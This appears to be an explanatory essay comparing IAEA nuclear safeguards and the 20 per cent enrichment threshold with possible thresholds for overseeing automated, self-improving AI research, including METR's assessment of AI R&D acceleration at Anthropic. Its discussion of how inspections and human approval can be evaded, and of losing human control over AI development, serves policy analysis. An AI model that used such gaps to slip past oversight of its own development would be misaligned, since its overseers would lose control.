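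A government could try to hide a diversion by falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. The agency has ways to detect all three. It compares the shipments one plant reports with the receipts another reports. Between visits, it relies on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras that record movements around a store or fuel pool, so inspectors do not have to remeasure the same drum every time. But a government could also remove amounts too small to distinguish from measurement error, and the agency has no simple way to detect that.

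### How much matters, and how soon

The 1972 model sets the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency had to put numbers on both parts of that phrase. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude that someone could make a bomb. It allows for unavoidable losses in processing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon. (The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and American officials have since declassified the fact that 4 kg can be enough.)

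The agency based its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates below combine the IAEA's figures for quantities and conversion times with the deadlines given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
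|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

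The conversion times assume a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon. Such a state could finish the nuclear parts before the one-month deadline passed. A less prepared state would need longer, so the deadline makes more sense as a guide to how often inspectors should visit than as a guarantee of warning. The agency can also relax the deadlines for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared work.

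### What the balance misses at a large plant

Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan whose opening has been delayed many times, can process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 per cent of used fuel is plutonium, so about 8,000 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. An uncertainty of 1 per cent in measuring it comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because this figure is a standard deviation, the plant's balance would be more than 80 kg from zero in about one year in three, even if no plutonium had been diverted.

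The agency must decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. Its expert advisers recommended catching a real diversion at least 90 to 95 per cent of the time, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time. Holding false alarms to 5 per cent puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A diversion of exactly 132 kg would trip that alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

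smallest loss detectable with confidence = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the classic version of this calculation in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group. Lyman gives Miller's result as 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Miller used the same formula, so his lower total implies that he assumed about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year.

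The theft of a single bomb's worth is much less likely to be detected. Eight kilograms is a tenth of a standard deviation, so a state that took that much would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it had taken nothing. A state that took 100 kg would set it off roughly one time in three.

The agency knew about this problem. For some years it judged large plants by what their instruments could detect instead of by the significant quantity, but it had dropped that looser standard from its criteria by 1991. Some observers thought the agency was tightening its rules, while Lyman suspected that the change hid an embarrassing number. He also argued in 2005 that measurement had barely improved since Miller wrote, because the IAEA still listed 1 per cent for reprocessing plants, as it does today. That figure is weak evidence, since the agency set its values in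 the 1970s as levels an ordinary plant could achieve, and they may not reflect what the best current instruments can do. Better instruments would not solve the problem anyway. Shirley Johnson, who had led the agency's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the plant far from the goal. By the formula above, 0.7 per cent is still about 184 kg.

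An AI rule that allowed a large amount of automated research but no more could fail in the same way, because a forbidden project might be smaller than the error in measuring the total.

### Further measures at large plants

More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. About 154 kg of plutonium would pass through a plant of Rokkasho's size in a week, so with weekly balances the detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg by the same formula. Miller also found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the clean-out. Operators therefore estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant keeps running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. One system at Rokkasho, designed to measure relatively pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, had a total uncertainty of 6 per cent.

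Frequent balances also help less against slow diversion. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, too little for a weekly balance to detect. Statistical tests that combine many weeks of balances recover some of the lost sensitivity, but by then the material has been gone for months.

Other measures do not depend on the material balance. Operators have begun to put seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and some plants have cameras on the used-fuel pool and on the route to the machines that chop up the fuel. Cameras and seals cannot cover the network of pipes, valves and pumps in between. Johnson wrote in 2009 that inspectors could do many of the extra checks on short-notice visits at random times, which would leave an operator less time to restore a plant to its declared state. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues complained that nobody had yet put such measures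 into practice there.

J. E. Lovett was more optimistic than Miller in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective", an article in a July 1990 newsletter of the American Physical Society (APS 1990). The case for optimism is that a diverter has to beat several checks at once. It must get the material past cameras and radiation detectors and keep its false records consistent, without knowing whether the year's measurement errors will hide the loss or make it look larger. Detection does not have to be certain to deter a government, which might not accept even a one-in-three chance of exposure. However, the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards called full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success, and inspectors most need the system in a country that will not cooperate.

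Resolving a shortfall can take far longer than the IAEA's one-month deadline for detecting diverted plutonium. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it in place was uncertain by about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. In November 1996, after a clean-up costing 100 million dollars, the operator announced that it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

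At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked for eight months before anyone noticed, releasing solution that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The company's accountants spotted the discrepancy before the safety staff, several of whose instruments were not working. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had access to the accounts but apparently noticed no sooner.

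Neither case involved a known theft. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that countries should not build or expand such plants until safeguards meet their own goals. The evidence comes mostly from older plants, which Lyman concedes were not designed with inspection in mind. Even so, the failures happened in two cooperative countries with modern industries, and working out what a discrepancy meant often took longer than finding it.

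### Is the declaration complete?

Every calculation so far tests whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that the material a state reported is where the state says it is. Inspectors must also ask whether the declaration is *complete*, meaning that the state has no other material or plants that it never reported. The 1972 model covered all nuclear material, so the agency was already entitled to ask this, but in practice its inspectors concentrated on declared sites.

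Iraq exposed the gap in these checks. Under its 1972 safeguards agreement, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the reactor fuel in place. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement allows. Satellite images and information from a defector helped them decide where to look. In June a team photographed a convoy of lorries removing heavy equipment from a military site, and Iraqi soldiers fired shots into the air to drive the inspectors off.

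The lorries carried parts of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to build more. Thousands of Iraqis had worked on the programme, some at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter. Iraqi scientists had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium in laboratories under safeguards.

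The accounts could help detect the diversion of declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work before it had extracted any. The agency had that fuel in its accounts and would have found it missing at the next inspection. But the much larger calutron programme used undeclared material and buildings, and was discovered only after Iraq lost the war.

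An AI inspectorate would also have to ask both questions. A company might accurately describe its automated research at one site while it or an unmonitored rival ran more elsewhere.

### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, getting less than 100 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and collected samples of the plutonium and the waste.

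A laboratory can work out when plutonium was separated from used fuel. Some of the plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the separation took place. The North Korean samples indicated separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but the government had declared only one. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium the inspectors had received, so there had to be more plutonium that they had not seen.

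The samples proved that the declaration was wrong but could not show how much plutonium was missing. Outside estimates ran from very little to enough for one or two bombs. To find out, the agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites it suspected of holding reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT.

North Korea's officials controlled the records and buildings and chose what to show inspectors, but they could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. This made the evidence unusually strong, because most past activities that a government declares leave no such independent record.

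The agency then made environmental sampling routine. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over floors, walls or equipment, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may be about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They can measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a plant's operator claims to make only fuel enriched to 4 per cent, a particle of uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, because second-hand equipment and clothes can carry dust from elsewhere. The agency later found that this had happened with centrifuge parts that Iran had imported.

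### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to improve its ability to check whether declarations were complete. It separated the proposed reforms it could make under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited, from those that required new legal powers. The second group became the model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540). Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the years before 1991 as a separate stage in the development of the safeguards system and connect the later reforms to a change in the inspectors' professional culture.

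In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol reports its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and its factories for items such as centrifuge parts. It also reports its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. It reports government research on the fuel cycle even if the research involves no nuclear material. This is the part of safeguards closest to a rule on declaring AI research, because the state declares an activity rather than a substance.

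The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places beyond the usual measurement points to check that the state's declaration is complete. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The state may shield commercial secrets. Inspectors cannot search anywhere at any time, and they need a reason to choose one location over another. Satellite images, trade records and information from other governments can provide that reason. Lyman notes that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure that inspectors would find every hidden activity.

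If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work in a country with the protocol, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. For a country with only the older type of agreement, its conclusion covers only the declared material.

Countries that receive the broader conclusion get lighter inspections at some of their plants. The agency reasons that diverted material would need further processing in a hidden plant, so diversion is less useful if no such plant exists. Kuperman and colleagues object that this depends on the agency finding every hidden plant, and on the diverter not sending the material to a second country. They support the search for hidden plants but oppose weakening the accounting at known ones in exchange. Their objection is strongest for separated plutonium and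 highly enriched uranium, which need the least further processing. The agency's reasoning holds up better for low-enriched uranium, since a state would still need an enrichment plant to make it usable in weapons.

### The size of the system

In its Safeguards Statement for 2024, the IAEA reported on 190 states. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Safeguards cover well over 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, most of it plutonium inside used fuel. The agency spends roughly 160 million euros a year on safeguards from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions, but funding has not kept up with demand, according to an undated IAEA leaflet.

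Inspection coverage varies by country. The five recognised weapon states offer a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks a few to inspect. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, inspectors check only specified items. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a simplified agreement that suspends most inspections. In 2005 the IAEA decided that the original version of this agreement was too lax. In 2025 it told its members that it could no longer draw any conclusion about the states that had not updated theirs.

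Even a state with a full agreement can shut inspectors out. In June 2026 the agency reported that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, and it could not say where the country's enriched uranium was (ETV Bharat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says It's Been Unable To Inspect Iranian Facilities*, 2026).

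## Where is the line in enrichment, and where could it be in AI research?

Laboratories can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample to a small fraction of one per cent, so governments base many nuclear rules on that share. The most important threshold is 20 per cent. A comparable rule for automated AI research would need something to measure and a threshold. People have suggested several candidates, and the enrichment threshold is a useful standard for judging them, partly because it is less clear-cut than it looks.

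### What each level of enrichment is for

The last two columns of this table show how close each level is to weapon-grade uranium. The calculation behind them follows.

| Share of uranium-235 | Main uses | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | Heavy-water reactors, and the raw material for enrichment | 0 | 218 kg |
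| 3 to 5 per cent | Most power reactors | 74 per cent (at 4 per cent) | 27 kg |
| Just under 20 per cent | Research reactors, medical isotopes, many planned small reactors | 92 per cent | 4.6 kg |
| 60 per cent | Almost no civilian use | 98 per cent | 1.5 kg |
| 90 per cent | Weapons, American and British submarines, a few research reactors | 100 per cent | 1 kg |

International rules class enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20 per cent and highly enriched at or above it. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA assumes that less material is enough for a first bomb and sets a shorter deadline for detecting a diversion. Makers of research-reactor fuel usually aim for 19.75 per cent, to stay just under the line.

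Hardly anyone needs uranium enriched to 60 per cent for peaceful work, which is why Iran alarmed other governments when it began producing it in 2021. A weapon designer could use it without enriching it further, though the bomb would be heavier. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched to an average of only about 80 per cent.

### Why most of the work comes early

A plant that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has done more than nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90 per cent. Counting atoms shows why. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 24 at 4 per cent enrichment, four at 20 per cent and about one-ninth at 90 per cent. Reaching 4 per cent therefore means removing well over a hundred atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and going from there to 90 per cent removes about 24 more.

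Engineers measure this effort in separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac worked out the idea during the Second World War. He wanted to give each kilogram of uranium a value that depended only on its enrichment, chosen so that a separating machine adds the same total value per hour whatever mixture it is fed. If x is the share of uranium-235, the function that does this is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

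The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

work = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. (The waste, called tails, still contains some uranium-235, because extracting the last of it is not worth the effort.) Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, the tails are 0.3 per cent and the product is 1 kg at 90 per cent. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so the plant needs 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails:

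work = 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689) ≈ 193 units

Starting from 4 per cent uranium, the same kilogram takes only about 50 more units, compared with about 16 from 20 per cent and about 4 from 60 per cent. Subtracting each figure from 193 and dividing the result by 193 gives the 74, 92 and 98 per cent in the table.

These shares also assume that the later steps leave tails at least as rich as natural uranium, so the operator can feed them back into the start of the plant. If the operator instead stripped the tails down to 0.3 per cent at every step, finishing would take less 4 per cent uranium but more work, and the shares would be 66, 90 and 98 per cent. The assumption therefore affects the figure for power-reactor fuel but hardly changes the others.

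So a country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to enrich that uranium for a bomb. The time the rest takes depends on how many centrifuges it has. The 20 per cent threshold comes late in the process, when little of the enrichment work remains.

### The dispute over 20 per cent

The critical mass of uranium metal rises smoothly as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20 per cent. A bare sphere enriched to 90 per cent or more can sustain a chain reaction at a little over 50 kg. At 20 per cent the sphere has to weigh roughly 800 kg, and below about 5 or 6 per cent no amount of metal can sustain a chain reaction. American officials chose 20 per cent in the 1950s, when the country was starting to export research reactors, because a bomb seemed impractical at that level.

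Kemp, Lyman and colleagues challenged that judgement in *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Science, 2024). High-assay fuel is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, and many designers of small reactors want to use it. The group, which included Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, estimated that several hundred kilograms to about a tonne of 19.75 per cent uranium could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima, with no further enrichment. Research reactors had needed kilograms of the material, but some of the new power reactors would need tonnes, so a single site could hold enough for such an explosion. The group suggested that limiting civilian fuel to 10 or 12 per cent would be a reasonable compromise, and asked Congress to commission a new review by weapon experts.

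People who defend the existing line reply that such a device would be very hard to build and deliver. It would be enormous, and stray neutrons from uranium-238 can start the reaction before the pieces have come together. They also say that a government holding tonnes of this fuel would find it simpler to enrich some of it further. The figures support this, since going from 20 per cent to 90 takes about 430 units of enrichment work for one significant quantity, against about 5,400 from natural uranium. But the argument assumes that whoever has the fuel also has centrifuges, and a thief or a country that imports its fuel may have none. International security guidance already partly reflects the concern about fuel below 20 per cent, because it recommends stronger protection for large amounts above 10 per cent than below it.

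Outsiders cannot settle how well a bomb made from 20 per cent enriched uranium would work, because governments classify the relevant calculations. Still, the dispute shows that even an old, precise and almost universally accepted threshold can be in doubt. The physics is the same as in the 1950s, but the amount of uranium people want to keep just below the line has changed.

### What a good threshold needs

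The 20 per cent line has lasted because it works reasonably well in four ways. Inspectors can measure enrichment, and two laboratories given the same sample will agree. The line is tied to the danger, since both the critical mass and the work left to reach weapons grade fall as enrichment rises. Its meaning is stable, because 19.75 per cent enrichment meant the same thing in 1960 as it does today. Most civilian use falls below the line, with a wide gap between the 5 per cent uranium that power stations buy and the 20 per cent at which strict controls begin.

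The line restricts the uranium a plant produces but not the machines it uses, which is a large limitation that matters for AI. A plant that enriches uranium only to 4 per cent complies fully, even though it owns everything it needs to enrich it further.

### The share of research that AI leads

The published figure that looks most like an enrichment level is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads while people supervise. Anthropic calls this level AL4 in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, which grades its research by how much autonomy Claude had. By Anthropic's count, the share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

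A rule could say that AI may lead no more than a fixed share of a company's research, but that share would be hard to measure. Someone would have to divide the research into pieces, decide whether AI led each one, and choose whether to count the pieces by number, hours or compute. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make such ratings. A company near the limit could also lower its AI share by splitting human work into more pieces, without changing anything important.

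The index also doesn't account for how important each piece of work is. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November that outside evaluators had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work if that quarter is mostly routine experiments. But a company that scores 60 per cent on the index while people choose every important direction might be safer than one that scores 20 per cent while AI decides what the next model learns from.

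The index does even worse on stability. A limit of 10 per cent would have looked generous in February, when it was more than ten times the level Anthropic reported, but the company would have been far over it by August. Enrichment rules work partly because power stations have needed about the same fuel for decades, whereas AI companies' ordinary practice seems to pass any given percentage within months. The index does better on the last property, because a limit on AI-led AI research would not affect a hospital or a bank that uses AI for its own work.

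### A doubling of the pace

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a different line. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, does not seem close to this. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

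The policy attaches conditions to the doubling. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without that help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to speed up further if it continues. Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

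This threshold is more closely tied to the danger than the share of work is. People fear self-improvement because models may become more capable faster than anyone can test them or adapt to them, and the pace measures that directly. It also reflects the whole company's output, so splitting up tasks would not help a company evade the threshold.

If AI speeds up only research methods, those methods also have to improve more than twice as fast for total AI progress to double. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. When a fraction s of normal progress comes from better methods, the required speedup in methods is 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds.

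Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which makes research output proportional to the square root of each. Labour productivity then has to rise by the square of the required factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she estimates that labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster.

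The result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour counted for only 30 per cent of research output instead of half, a factor of 2.5 in methods would need labour to be about 21 times as productive. Under either assumption, the doubling line comes late, as the 20 per cent line does in enrichment, because a company that reaches it has already automated a great deal.

### What METR found at Anthropic

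Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, carried out a serious test of the doubling line at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

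METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of an index, published by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks. It compared how fast successive models' scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

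They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Staff told them that AI was helping researchers far more than it was working alone.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for a smaller model. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it counted newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between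 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Anthropic employees' own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated in informal polls on the office chat system in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. Cotra notes that this matches her estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for this kind of evidence in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey's small sample and framing.

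Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it submitted a full report of about 100 pages. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and it would apply to any public threshold of this kind. Evidence that a company has crossed the threshold also describes how it did so, whereas a uranium sample that tests at 60 per cent does not show anyone how to build a centrifuge.

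The sceptics also included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics argued that the redactions left the public study without enough empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this, because Anthropic also uses compute to run Claude as a researcher and may simply be buying more machine labour. The difference matters to a regulator because a loop driven by spending slows when the money runs short, whereas a loop driven by cleverer models might not.

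### How Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the study and had to tell investors about its risks. As a result, it made an unusual series of dated statements about a threshold.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved,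 at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

By Zinner's account, the share-offering documents then went through three versions in about two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, its technical report on Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

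The statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other a forecast, but they show how little the line resembles a laboratory result. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it, so the same data support either answer. The share sale, worth up to 64.4 billion dollars according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), gave Anthropic reasons both to impress buyers with its speed and to avoid frightening them. Investors at least have some protection, because a company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus.

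Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration was sensible, because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them. But a threshold that depends on forecasts is harder for an inspector to verify. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe publicly.

A government that adopted this line would face two more problems. A ratio needs a baseline, and once every leading company uses AI heavily, nobody can observe what the pace would have been without it. The baseline becomes a historical estimate that the parties can argue about indefinitely. The line also measures how fast a company is progressing, not how capable its AI is. A weak company that copied its rivals' methods might double its pace without coming near anything dangerous, while the leader could become dangerous at one and a half times its old speed. Enrichment rules avoid this second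 problem because they apply to how enriched the uranium is, not how fast the plant enriches it.

Crossing the line did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for the company to record its own development work more closely, protect better against theft and test its models more systematically. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

### The length of task a model can do unaided

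A regulator could test the model instead of relying on the company's internal records. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the longest task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, so a line set at a given task length is easier to check than the other candidates.

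METR's time-horizon estimates have risen quickly. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about three and a half hours. By the spring of 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues extended the trend and suggested that agents might manage a full working week of software engineering by early 2027. To enforce a legal limit of a week, a regulator would need a large set of week-long tasks that no model had seen, and would have to keep writing new ones. Longer tasks are also slower and more expensive to test, so measurement would get harder as models approached the limit.

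A limit on how long AI agents can work without help would also fall in the wrong place. Customers pay for agents that can work for days, and most use them for things unrelated to improving AI. A limit low enough to prevent automated research would ban the product for everybody. If the limit were raised to spare customers, a company could probably still run thousands of agents on shorter research tasks. AI agents have no obvious counterpart to the gap between reactor fuel and bomb material.

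### Human approval of each step

In 2024, scientists proposed a red line under which AI may improve AI only with human approval and assistance. This line needs no numerical threshold and would not go out of date as models improved. It is also closely tied to the feared danger, which is losing control of AI. It would allow most current work, because METR found that people at Anthropic still direct the research.

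It is hard to measure, because a manager can approve work without following it. A company may run thousands of machine-designed experiments in a week, and it could define a "step" as one experiment or as the whole week's programme. If reviewers had to approve every experiment, they would soon approve them without reading them, but if they approved only the programme, the machines would decide most of what happens inside it. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose sight of processes in ways that people would find hard to understand and control.

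There are ways to make approval less of a formality. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. An inspector could go further and slip flawed proposals into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch, as airport authorities do with images of weapons on baggage scanners. Inspectors could then compare catch rates between companies. Nobody appears to have tried this for AI research, and staff might learn to spot the planted proposals.

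Anthropic is experimenting with a narrower line. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The objection is fair and would apply to any research ban defined by subject. But the 14 days are easy to count, and an outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check what the new model did in that time.

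### Weak recursion, strong recursion and everything in between

Some of the disagreement about thresholds exists because people use "self-improvement" to mean different things. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes that his views are his own, separates two meanings in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a major input to making better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the material for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball believes strong recursion has never happened.

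He accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. His main argument is that somebody has to specify METR's "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that at Anthropic it is usually human researchers working towards goals set by human managers. He would support laws around the world requiring people to keep practical control of AI development, and he favours outside evaluators inside the largest companies. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because companies have done so for years and because their safety work depends on it. They use AI to watch other AI agents and to strengthen their defences against hackers.

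Ball's employer would be among the first companies affected by a ban, so his conclusion serves its interests. The distinction is still useful because it separates ordinary industrial practice from the loss of human control, as a good threshold should. But research can pass from one to the other without any single event marking the change. People might first stop writing the code, then stop choosing the experiments, then approve the machine's list of goals with small changes. Every stage before the last would count as weak recursion, and by the last it might be hard to go back. Like the ban on manufacturing a nuclear weapon, a rule against only strong recursion would apply at the end of the process and leave the earlier steps unrestricted.

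The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on security and new technology, defines recursive self-improvement in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* as a process in which a system improves its own design, training or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This definition covers gradual change, since people can still be involved. By this standard, the institute sees self-improvement already emerging inside leading companies, whereas Ball sees only weak recursion in the same companies.

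The institute wants to work with developers, evaluators and governments to identify thresholds for action, and it acknowledges there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, a coordinated response or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, its first article on the subject, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Assessing configurations means looking at how a company has connected its models, tools and permissions, as well as how capable a model is. That seems promising, because an inspector could check whether an agent can start a training run without a person, much as IAEA inspectors check a plant's pipes against its declared design, though this would not show how good the agent was at research.

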